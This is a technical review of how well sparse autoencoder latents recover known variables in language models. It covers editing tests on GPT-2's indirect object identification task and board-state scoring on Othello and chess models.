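Makelov and colleagues select latents in two ways. In the first, interpretation-agnostic editing, the greedy algorithm can use any latents that are active on the source or the target. It starts afresh for each pair of prompts, so it may remove different latents to delete Mary from different sentences. This avoids penalising an SAE whose latents for Mary each cover different contexts, but a good score does not mean that anyone could identify the "Mary" latent in advance.

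In interpretation-aware editing, researchers rank the latents by F1 score beforehand. To change Mary to Mike, they remove the $k/2$ active latents with the highest F1 for "IO = Mary" and add the $k/2$ latents active on the target with the highest F1 for "IO = Mike". They ignore the distance to the target activation when choosing latents, but still take the strengths of the added latents from the target. This is a harder test, because the latents that best track a name must also be the ones that change the model's behaviour.

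### Standard SAEs reconstruct well but edit poorly

Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs on activations from 20,000 IOI prompts. They trained full-distribution SAEs on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that they treat as GPT-2's pre-training data. Their first task SAEs used the standard design, with 1,024 latents for each 64-dimensional activation, and most had fewer than 25 latents active at a time. The full-distribution SAEs each had 8,192 latents, and most of these SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 on web text.

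The standard task SAEs did fairly well on sufficiency and necessity. In their May 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues described the reconstructions as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised ones, while in the version published at ICLR 2025 they called them good. In both versions, the full-distribution SAEs did notably worse, probably because indirect object identification sentences make up a tiny part of web text, so using latents on them does little to reduce an SAE's training loss across all of that text.

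The task SAEs in the preprint could edit Pos, but IO only to a small extent. Their most successful edits used more latents and removed more weight than the supervised edits, though they did not replace the whole reconstruction. Makelov and colleagues later called the benefit of allowing more than two changes marginal. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still edit them poorly, because the same latents can mix the name and the order.

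Edit accuracy for S was again uninformative at most locations. The exception was the queries of the name mover heads, where the SAE edits of S clearly failed.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether the learned directions helped by training standard task SAEs with decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values. These SAEs had to approximate each activation as a sparse sum of random vectors, and their edits were much worse than those of ordinary task SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random decoders came close to fully trained ones on several other tests, so the editing test is more sensitive to the quality of the decoder vectors than many of the usual measures.

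The full-distribution SAEs performed about as badly as the frozen ones. They often needed 32 or more changes to have a statistically significant effect, and sometimes 32 weren't enough. The weight removed often approached 1. These SAEs typically have 2 to 12 active latents on web text, so 32 changes may well replace the entire reconstruction, in which case the test can't show whether the latents separate the attributes. Makelov and colleagues also noticed that full-distribution SAEs with fewer active latents generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on web text.

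An earlier experiment was more favourable to SAEs without task-specific training, but it compared them with a weaker baseline. On the same kind of task, Cunningham and colleagues edited residual stream activations by replacing the values of some latents with their values from another prompt. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities remained from those on the other prompt. Editing the latents brought the probabilities closer with fewer replacements and smaller edits than editing the directions from principal component analysis, along which the activations vary most. They did not compare the latents with supervised directions, so their result is consistent with a large gap between the two.

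### Latents that track names and positions

The full-distribution SAEs contained interpretable latents for the task, even though edits made with them worked poorly. Makelov and colleagues scored every latent that was active on the prompts against a list of possible descriptions. The list included single values such as "IO is Mary", combinations of a name and its position, the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of names. They gave each latent the description with the highest F1 score, and many latents in both kinds of SAE scored above 0.8.

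The threshold has to be high because even a latent that is always active gets a middling F1 for a description as common as "the IO name comes first". A good fit is also easier to get with groups of names, because Makelov and colleagues built each group from the names that best matched the latent. Groups could have up to 10 names for task SAEs and up to 30 for full-distribution SAEs.

The descriptions agreed with what was already known about the heads. Latents in the duplicate token heads tended to indicate the repeated name, latents in the induction and S-Inhibition heads carried information about that name's position, and latents in the name movers' outputs indicated the IO name. The descriptions also suggested details that the original circuit analysis had not reported. For example, L7H3 was the only head with a significant number of latents for gender.

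In the output of name mover L9H9, one latent had an F1 of 0.95 for the name Ashley. Another had an F1 of 0.86 for a group of 23 names, 12 of which begin with E, including Emily, Ethan and Emma. On web text, this second latent was active just before words beginning with E, and it raised the logits of those words. It therefore seems to be a latent for an initial letter that looks like a latent for a group of names when the only inputs are IOI prompts. A researcher could use it to help change Emily to Paul, but not Emily to Ethan.

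Makelov and colleagues also tested whether the latents with the best descriptions mattered to the model. In the name movers' outputs, they changed the latents whose descriptions had an F1 score above a threshold to their values on a prompt with a different IO name, and kept all the other latents fixed. With a threshold of 0.6, this worked well at making the model predict the new name, but it worked much less well at 0.7 and 0.8. When they instead fixed only the latents above 0.8 and changed all the others, the model still predicted the original name. The best-described latents therefore carry enough information about the name to preserve the prediction but not enough to change it. The rest is spread over latents with less accurate descriptions, so editing only the best-described latents leaves some information about the old name in place.

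### Gated and TopK SAEs come close

Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, repeated the editing test with better SAEs. He compared standard, gated and TopK SAEs, all trained on task prompts. For the standard and gated designs, he searched over four strengths of the sparsity penalty and 14 checkpoints from each training run, or 56 candidates per location. He chose the candidate whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. The training procedure also improved, with a more careful method of restarting latents that had stopped activating and a learning rate that fell to zero by the end.

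When edits removed only one latent and added one, the gated SAEs were much more accurate than the standard ones. They removed more weight than the supervised edits, but far from all of it. The TopK SAEs were better still in most cases. Makelov describes SAE features as "on par" with supervised dictionaries and, a little more cautiously, writes that TopK SAEs "can almost match" them. The ICLR version includes these experiments and reports that standard SAEs are markedly worse than the supervised dictionaries, while gated and especially TopK SAEs are competitive with them.

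The match was closest when the greedy algorithm was free to choose the latents. Selecting them by F1 score made the edits noticeably worse, and the TopK SAEs then lost their advantage over the gated ones for IO edits. This fits the finding that some information about a name is in latents with low F1 scores.

The published conclusions about SAEs changed considerably in about a year. In an early workshop version, Makelov and colleagues reported "both successes and failures". In the May 2024 preprint, they concluded that SAEs were less successful than supervised features at controlling the model, and in the final version they found the best SAEs competitive. The test stayed almost the same, so the improvement came from the SAEs and from how Makelov selected them. They had warned in the preprint that their SAEs were not thoroughly tuned and that better ones might be possible. The preprint's negative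 result for task SAEs applied mostly to one design and one training procedure. The same could be true of its negative result for full-distribution SAEs, since those also used the standard design and Makelov and colleagues did not report IOI edits with gated or TopK versions.

In the search, sparsity was a better predictor of successful edits than the share of the logit difference that the reconstructions recovered. A researcher who picks the SAE with the most faithful reconstructions may therefore pick a poor one for editing.

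### Similar vectors for names, but not for order

An SAE can match the supervised edits without having learned the supervised vectors, because the greedy algorithm can find a different solution for every prompt. The cosine similarity between latents and their closest supervised vectors gives some idea of how often this happens. For the standard and gated SAEs selected for editing, the average similarity was substantial for IO but fairly low for Pos.

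Some of this difference may be an artefact. The supervised dictionary has about 200 IO vectors and only two Pos vectors, so even a random latent is more likely to resemble an IO vector. In a 64-dimensional space, two random vectors typically have a similarity of about 1/8, positive or negative, but the highest of 200 such similarities will usually be around a third. The low values for Pos also fit these SAEs' tendency to split Pos among many latents, which is known as over-splitting.

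The gated SAEs' latents were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors than the standard SAEs' latents were, even though the gated SAEs' edits were better. So similarity to the supervised vectors is not a reliable measure of how useful an SAE's latents are. The gated SAEs may also have picked up structure in the activations that one average vector per name leaves out.

### What the match depends on

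The final comparison is narrower than the phrase "match supervised features" suggests. It includes one kind of IO edit, in the outputs of the name movers and their backups, and Pos edits at five sets of locations. It leaves out S, which is reasonable because edit accuracy reveals little about S. But S is also the attribute for which the preprint found a clear failure, in the name movers' queries. In L10H0, a name mover, SAEs found latents for most IO names but very few S names, a case of occlusion. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether gated and TopK SAEs overcame this problem.

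The successful SAEs were also trained only on IOI prompts. These prompts come from a few templates and differ mainly in the two names, their order, and some places and objects. The decoder bias can capture anything that stays constant across the prompts, such as the grammar, so the names and their order account for much of the variation left for the latents to explain. Restricting the data is therefore a weak form of supervision, because the SAE gets no labels for the indirect object but is trained on data with little else to learn. The supervised dictionary's averages also come from IOI prompts, so the comparison is fair. But people usually want SAEs for cases where they don't already know the task.

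Makelov also used knowledge of the answer to set the number of active latents in the TopK SAEs. Each activation had exactly three, because the supervised dictionary describes each prompt with three attributes. This makes the edits easy to compare, because the three latents' weights add up to 1 and removing one takes away a third of the reconstruction on average. A researcher with an unfamiliar task would not know to choose three and could not learn the right number from the SAE's training objective. The gated SAEs did not have a fixed number, but the strongest of the four sparsity penalties also gave about three or four active latents, and Makelov chose among the penalties by looking at the edits.

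The SAE edits' biggest advantage is perhaps that the greedy algorithm has access to the target activation. A supervised edit from Mary to Mike always uses the same two vectors. For an SAE edit, the algorithm chooses the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, and takes their strengths from the target as well. Anyone who has the target activation could insert it directly, without an SAE. High edit accuracy with a small weight is therefore evidence that the latents keep the attributes apart, which is what the test is for, but not that someone could use them to change the model's behaviour without first computing the answer. The interpretation-aware edits are closer to that situation, and the SAEs did worse on them.

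But these advantages cannot explain the whole result. The standard SAEs and those with frozen decoders also trained on task prompts, and the greedy algorithm could use the target activation for them too, yet their edits were much worse. Makelov's selection of checkpoints isn't essential either, because the TopK SAEs did well with only the last checkpoint and a fixed number of latents. On this narrow set of prompts, gated and TopK SAEs seem to learn directions that separate the IO name and the order from the rest of the activation.

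A stricter test would fix the latents in advance and try them on new sentences. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for indirect object identification (IOI) and for subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between forms such as "is" and "are". It selects latents using one set of templates and words and tests them on another. From 50 candidates, it repeatedly adds the latent that most increases the success rate on 256 selection examples. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, edits with five latents from standard SAEs succeeded in 0% of test cases. Two variants meant to deal with unusually large activations reached 34% and 26%. Agreement is a different task with different variables, so these results do not contradict the IOI results, but they show that a small set of latents chosen in advance can fail completely.

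### The greater-than task and the "both" task

Makelov and colleagues tried the editing test on two other tasks, with contrasting results. In the greater-than task, which also uses GPT-2 Small, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 15. The attribute to edit is the last two digits of the first year, which ranged from 01 to 20. They trained standard SAEs on task prompts and edited the outputs of seven attention heads. Exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as the true counterfactual activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% for no intervention. They scored the predictions as a choice between two classes, so guessing could achieve 50%.

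This result is better than standard SAEs achieved on IOI, but the test is also easier, because there is only one attribute to edit and an imprecise edit can't damage a second one. Makelov and colleagues don't report the weight removed or the accuracy of a supervised edit for this task. An SAE could also reach 90% by replacing almost the whole activation with each swap.

The "both" task has two attributes and uses SAEs trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues wrote it for a four-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each prompt, a child loves an animal and a sport, and the last words are "really loved both". The model can continue with either, so they scored the two attributes separately. The model gets the animal right if the correct animal has a higher logit than the other five in the data set, and the sport right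 if the correct sport has a higher logit than the other eight. Without intervention, the model was correct on 75.9% of animals and 85.5% of sports.

They edited the residual stream at the word "both" in the last layer. When they inserted the activation from a prompt with a different animal, the model was correct about the new animal 77.1% of the time. The supervised edit again used differences between averages. It reached 73%, while accuracy on the sport stayed at 82.8%. Supervised vectors can therefore separate the two attributes in this activation.

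Exchanging as many as eight SAE latents did not recover the full effect of the supervised edit. Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 latents, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time, and exchanged 2, 4, 6 or 8 latents. Accuracy on the other attribute remained high and almost unchanged, so the edits were precise, but they removed only part of the old animal or sport and added only part of the new one.

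This is the only one of these experiments to use a newer SAE design with general training data, and its SAEs fell short of the supervised vectors. It doesn't show which difference from the IOI experiment was responsible. The SAEs were trained on whole stories instead of a template, but they also had 32 or 64 active latents instead of three. If four latents are removed and four added, an edit replaces at most an eighth of the active latents, while a single swap in the IOI experiment replaced a third. The full-distribution SAEs may have held all the information needed for a complete edit, but spread across more latents than the limit of eight allowed.

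## How do Othello and chess models supply known variables, and how are latents scored on them?

The prompts for indirect object identification have only three attributes, whereas a chess position has hundreds of known variables, because each of the 64 squares can be empty or hold one of 12 kinds of piece. Researchers can score an SAE on all these variables without first tracing a circuit, but they have to show that a model given only moves represents the board.

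### Two models trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, and the legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

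In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which have discs from the start. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board.

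On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the model's accuracy.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) introduced the chess model. It has the same number of layers, heads and dimensions as Othello-GPT, but was trained on 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. The games are in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and each character is a token, so the model has to combine several tokens to get one move. Karvonen and colleagues state that it predicts a legal move in 99.8% of cases, though Karvonen also gives a figure of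 99.6%. It scored 46% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

### A board that linear probes could not find

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the Othello board as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The best linear probes were wrong about 20.4% of the time, only modestly better than linear probes on an untrained network, which were wrong at least 26.7% of the time.

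They then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the error rate fell to 1.7%. A nonlinear probe might compute the board itself from information about the moves, instead of reading a board the model has already computed. But the same kind of probe had an error rate above 25% on the untrained network, so most of its success must depend on something the model learned.

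To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different board. For example, they might change a white disc on E6 to a black one. They repeatedly applied the update

$$a \leftarrow a - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

where $L$ is the probe's error relative to the altered board and $\alpha$ is the step size. They did this at the last token in five successive layers, because a change to a single layer leaves the old board in other activations that later layers can still use.

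If the altered board has $N$ legal moves, the model's $N$ highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted as errors the illegal moves among the top $N$ and the legal moves missing from them. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 cases, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. The model can't have memorised the right moves for an impossible board, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on the representation the probe found.

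### "Mine" and "yours"

Othello-GPT would have been a poor test for SAEs if it had represented the board nonlinearly. An SAE reconstructs activations by adding vectors, so if no direction corresponded to "black disc on E6", no latent could match it.

Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the labels were the problem. The model represents whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. One clue was a neuron that responded on odd moves to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same squares with the colours swapped. Black moves on odd turns and White on even ones, so in both cases D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds the current player's.

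Simple algebra explains why linear probes failed with the old labels. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $s$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then $m = c \times s$ is 1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the disc contributes $m v$ to the activation, where $v$ is a fixed vector. A black disc contributes $v$ on Black's turns and $-v$ on White's, and a white disc does the reverse, so both average to zero if the two turns are equally common. By the theorem behind the supervised dictionaries, a linear probe can learn nothing about a variable if the average activation is the same for all its values. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying $m$ by $s$, and Nanda suspects that the earlier probe had learned to do this.

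Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the two labelings. When squares were labeled black, white or empty, linear probes were right at most 75.0% of the time and nonlinear probes at most 98.7%. When squares were labeled mine, yours or empty, linear probes reached 99.6%. The 75% is about what a probe would score if it identified every empty square but did no better than chance on the colours of the rest. Roughly 53% of squares are empty on average, so such a probe would be right about 0.53 + 0.47/2, or 77%, of the time.

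The new labels also suit the task better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and with this representation it can use the same calculation for both.

Nanda and colleagues could then change the board with a simple addition:

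$$a' = a + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. When Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the more complicated method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. SAE latents also act on activations by addition, so this result makes the board a fair target for them. It doesn't establish that the model always uses the whole board, and they found signs that it sometimes doesn't late in the game.

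### The same labels work for chess

It was unclear whether these results depended on random games. Besides the 20 million random games, Li and colleagues had a much smaller collection of championship games, and a model trained on those made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. Karvonen reports that the linear methods had also worked poorly on that model. He suspected the model had too little data, and chose chess partly because so many games are available. The Lichess data set is 120 times the size of the larger of the two championship sources. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained language models on different amounts of Othello data, and found that they predicted the next move well when given a large amount.

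For every square, Karvonen trained a linear probe to choose between 13 options: empty or one of the 12 kinds of piece. He used one set of probes for White's turns and another for Black's, which has the same effect as labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours". In the eight-layer model, the probes were most accurate at layer 6, where they classified 99.1% of squares correctly. Probes on an untrained network classified 75.0% correctly, largely because many squares are empty. The F1 scores for individual kinds of piece ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 for the trained model and from 0.48 to 0.68 for the untrained one.

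His intervention deleted a piece that the model was about to move. He subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled five new moves. If the intervention works, the moves should be legal on a board without the piece. Only 41.0% of the original model's moves were legal on that board, mostly because the model kept moving the deleted piece. The intervention raised this to 90.4%.

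The edits had some side effects. In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the probes' readings of the model's other pawns less distinct. The share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.8% to 81.8%, but this is partly a sign that the edit worked, since a queen move to c2 is legal only on the edited board, where the pawn is gone.

These variables come from the rules of the games, whereas the names and positions in GPT-2 Small come from a circuit. The mechanism that computes the board was unknown when Karvonen and colleagues devised their tests. Mei has since proposed an algorithm for it in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*.

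### Board state properties

Karvonen and colleagues define a board state property as a function $g$ that assigns 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to every possible board. One group of properties describes which piece is on which square. Chess has 768 of these (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece), such as "my knight is on f3". Othello has 128 (64 squares times two kinds of disc).

The second group, for chess only, contains properties that matter for strategy or for finding legal moves. Twelve apply to the whole board, including whether there is a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king to capture), whether the player to move has a fork (an attack on several valuable pieces at once), and whether castling is still allowed. Two more sets have one property per square: whether the opponent threatens the square, and whether the player can legally move there. Othello has no strategy properties because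 Othello-GPT learned from random moves.

The strategy properties are less well established as known variables. Karvonen and colleagues chose them using their knowledge of chess and earlier work on AlphaZero, a very strong chess program. Linear probes recover some of them, including pins and forks, much less accurately than piece positions, so an SAE's lack of latents for those properties is only weak evidence against it.

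Some strategy properties are also visible in the text. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, even though the position already determines whether the king is in check. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that when White is in check but the plus sign is missing, almost none of the latents that normally predict check become active, and the model has almost a 40% chance of making an illegal move that ignores the check. Setting these latents to high values makes a king move much more likely, so they do affect the model. But their high scores on ordinary games come largely from one character, so those scores are poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model worked out from the position. Castling has a similar problem, because the notation records it as "0-0".

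The list leaves out some variables that the models represent. Nanda and colleagues found directions in Othello-GPT for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Karvonen's linear probe on the chess model distinguished strong players from weak ones with 88.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for a probe on an untrained network. Latents that represent these variables don't raise an SAE's score.

### Coverage

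Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after layer 6, where linear probes are accurate. To score a latent, they first decide when it counts as "on". Let $f_i(a)$ be the strength of latent $i$ on activation $a$, and let $f_i^{\max}$ be the highest strength it reaches in the data. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi_{i,t}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(a) > t \cdot f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

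With a threshold of 0.2, a latent with a maximum strength of 10 counts as on when its strength is above 2. An F1 score ignores strength, but the threshold recovers some of that information by removing weak false positives.

Coverage is then the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all the properties in a group $G$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

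An SAE has a coverage of 1 only if every property has a latent that identifies it without error. One latent can be the best match for several properties, and latents that match none of the listed properties don't lower the score.

The formula allows a different threshold for each property, but the accompanying description uses a single threshold for the whole group. Karvonen and colleagues try ten values from 0 to 0.9 and report the best coverage, which usually comes from 0, 0.1 or 0.2. A single threshold can never give a higher score than the formula, and will often give a slightly lower one.

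### Board reconstruction

Coverage gives no credit for combining latents, so if two latents each detect some of the cases of a knight on f3, only the better one counts. A latent for a common arrangement, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3, also scores poorly. When it is active, both pieces are almost always present, but it misses every position that has only one of them.

The second score, board reconstruction, assumes that a good latent is a reliable sign of something, even if it misses many cases. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find all the properties for which a latent has a precision of at least 0.95. They then predict the board in another 1,000 games with a simple rule:

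$$P_g(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(a) = 1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ with high precision for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Using separate games for scoring is important because pairing an SAE's 4,096 latents with 768 piece properties gives more than three million pairs, so some latents will have high precision by chance, especially if they are rarely active. Those matches should mostly fail on new games.

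Suppose that a property is true in 400 of 1,000 positions and that two latents indicate it. Latent A is on in 200 positions, and latent B is on in 150 others.

| Rule | Positions where it is on | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Latent B | 150 | 147 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| A or B | 350 | 343 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Coverage for this property would be 0.65, and B would not affect it. B's F1 is even lower than the 0.57 of a useless latent that is active in every position. But both latents pass the precision rule, and at least one of them is active in most of the positions that have the property.

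The precision rule has to be strict because joining latents with "or" also combines their mistakes. For example, ten latents might each be on in 200 positions and correct in 190 of them, a precision of 0.95. If they are all correct in the same 190 positions but each wrong in different ones, the combination is correct 190 times and wrong 100 times, so its precision is only 0.66.

The published score differs from this example because it follows whole boards instead of a single property. For each activation in the set of test positions $D$, Karvonen and colleagues compare the predicted pieces with the true board $b$ and compute an F1 score for that board. They then average over the boards:

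$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{a \in D} \max_t F_1(P(a);\, b)$$

If a board has 20 pieces that count, and the latents predict 17, of which 16 are correct, then precision is 16/17, recall is 16/20, and F1 is about 0.86.

Averaging over boards also gives more weight to common properties. A knight on f3 appears on many boards, so missing it lowers an SAE's reconstruction score much more than missing a king on a square that kings rarely occupy. Coverage weights both properties equally. So an SAE's reconstruction score can exceed its coverage because its latents work well in combination, or because it represents common properties better than rare ones.

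Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for recovering the board could give qualitatively different results. Their rule is easy to understand but discards a lot of information. A latent with a precision of 0.90 contributes nothing, and the rule can't combine evidence from two moderately reliable latents.

### Turns and squares that do not count

Karvonen and colleagues compute both scores using only activations from just before White's move, because latents usually represent the board from the point of view of the player to move. One of their latents is active for a knight on e7 when it is White's turn and for a knight on e2 when it is Black's. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back row. Counting all turns would be misleading because this latent would seem to respond to knights on two unrelated squares, whereas on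 White's turns alone it indicates a knight on e7.

In the chess text, the token before White's move is the full stop after the move number. Choosing this token also avoids tokens in the middle of a move, where there is no clear true board to compare with. After the "f" in "Nf3", for example, the knight's destination is still incomplete.

Empty squares do not count either. They are very common and fairly easy to predict, since even probes on the untrained chess model had an F1 of about 0.82 for them. Because they are excluded, an SAE with no active high-precision latents gets a reconstruction score of zero instead of credit for every empty square.

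The most important restriction in chess is to ignore pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces have not moved early in a game, so a latent that is active only around the third turn would be a high-precision indicator of rooks, kings and many pawns on their starting squares, even though it represents only how far the text has progressed.

Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect with an SAE trained on the first layer, where linear probes recover very little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score was 0.01 without the starting squares and 0.52 with them. Excluding both the starting squares and empty squares lowered the F1 score of linear probes on layer 6 only from 0.99 to 0.98.

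## How much of the board do SAE latents recover?

In a small Othello experiment from early 2024, an SAE recovered few of the board variables that linear probes could identify. The researchers trained their own version of Othello-GPT, along with linear probes that classified each square as empty, mine or yours. The 64 squares with three states each gave 192 variables. The probes identified 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. The 12 exceptions were the states of the four centre squares, which have discs on them from the start. The researchers then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on activations from layer 6. It had a latent with an AUROC above 0.9 for only 9 of the 180 variables.

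All nine latents tracked whether a square was empty. This is the easiest thing to know about a square, because a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the list of moves. The owner of a disc is harder to determine, since later moves may have flipped it. The best latent for ownership had an AUROC of 0.86 and tracked a corner, where discs can never flip. Away from the corners, the best AUROC was 0.83. By this standard, the SAE found none of the 120 variables for who owns a disc.

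Repeating the training with ten random seeds produced similar results. The SAEs consistently had latents for the squares around the centre, and a few had latents that scored above 0.9 for the owner of a corner disc. Some latents also seemed to predict whether a move was legal, but many of these were latents for empty squares, which predict legal moves fairly well because every legal move is to an empty square.

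Other latents had a clear meaning that was not on the list. One was strongly active when squares F2 to F6 all held white discs, and weakly active when the adjacent squares E2 to E6 all did. A latent like this is easy to interpret but a poor classifier for any single square.

The first SAE used the same weights for its encoder and decoder. The count rose from 9 to 33 of 180 with separate weights and with SAEs trained on earlier layers. Another group trained SAEs of several sizes on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original Othello-GPT and reported extremely similar results, but gave no numbers.

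### Single latents and whole boards

Later that year, Karvonen and colleagues obtained much better scores from more than 500 SAEs for each game. They used coverage, which takes the F1 score of the best single latent for each board state property, and board reconstruction, which combines all the latents that have a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. As a control, they also trained SAEs on copies of the chess and Othello models with random weights. The best scores for the pieces on the board were:

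| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on random-weight models | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAEs on trained models | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on trained models | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low reconstruction scores for the random-weight models are good evidence that the SAEs recovered something the trained models had learned. A random-weight model receives the same moves, so its activations still contain some information about which moves were played and how long the game has lasted, but that information was almost useless for reconstructing the board with high-precision latents.

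The combined latents did far better than the single ones. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to latents for common arrangements of pieces. In one chess SAE, for example, a white knight was on f3 in 98% of the positions where a certain latent was active. A black bishop was on g4 in 79% of those positions, and in 98% of the ones where the latent was above half its maximum strength. This latent helps locate both pieces, but it can't be a good classifier for either one if that piece often appears without the other.

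Even combined, the latents scored lower than the probes, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs do not capture all the information in the models' representations. But the reconstruction rule may cause part of the gap, because it discards information that a probe can use. The scores of 0.85 and 0.95 are therefore best read as lower limits on how much of the board the latents contain.

These scores are also the best from a large search. The SAE with the highest coverage may not be the one with the highest reconstruction score, and a single SAE trained with arbitrary settings would probably score lower.

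### The Othello coverage score has a ceiling of 0.667

The Othello coverage of 0.52 probably understates how much of the board the latents recover. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), who used the same evaluation suite in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that it excludes empty squares but still divides the total by 192. Only 128 properties remain (64 squares times two kinds of disc), so even a perfect SAE would have a coverage of 128/192, or 0.667. Cao et al. kept this scale to keep their numbers comparable with the earlier ones.

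If the published 0.52 is on the same scale, the average F1 score of the best latents is 0.52 × 1.5 = 0.78, and the random-weight score rises from 0.27 to about 0.41. A rough check supports this correction. A game starts with 4 discs and adds one with each move, so on average about 34 of the 64 squares, or 53%, have a disc, and a given square holds one of the current player's discs about 26.5% of the time. A latent that is always active would detect those discs with an F1 of 2 × 0.265/1.265, or 0.42. The corrected random-weight score is close to this, as expected if the latents carry little information about the board. Without the correction, the best latents for the random-weight model would on average score much worse than an always-active latent.

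The probes' score of 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation. The fairer comparison for single latents in Othello is therefore 0.78 against 0.99, still a clear gap but less than half the one in the table. The same issue would matter much less in chess, where empty squares account for only 64 of 832 combinations of square and content. Dividing by 832 instead of 768 would lower a true score of 0.52 to 0.48.

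### Two sets of chess scores

Karvonen and colleagues report lower scores for the chess board in an appendix than in their main results. The best SAE has a coverage of 0.41 in the appendix and 0.48 in the main results, and a reconstruction score of 0.67 compared with 0.85. They do not explain the difference.

The two sets of results seem to differ because they draw on different collections of SAEs, although nothing in the paper confirms this. A change in the scoring rules is probably not the cause, because the linear probes score 0.98 in both places and the SAEs on the random-weight model score 0.11 and 0.01 in both. A change such as counting pieces on their starting squares should have raised the random-weight scores sharply, since those pieces are easy to predict from the move number.

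Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained their own chess models and report a coverage of 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents, which falls between the other two coverage scores. Coverage between 0.4 and 0.5 therefore seems typical of good SAEs on chess. The reconstruction score is less certain, and it matters whether the latents miss a seventh of the board or a third.

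### Checks, pins and forks

The appendix also has scores for the strategy properties. In each cell of this table, the first number is for the trained chess model and the second is for the random-weight copy.

| Property | Linear probe F1 | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.06 | 0.92 / 0.00 |
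| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.07 | 0.13 / 0.00 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
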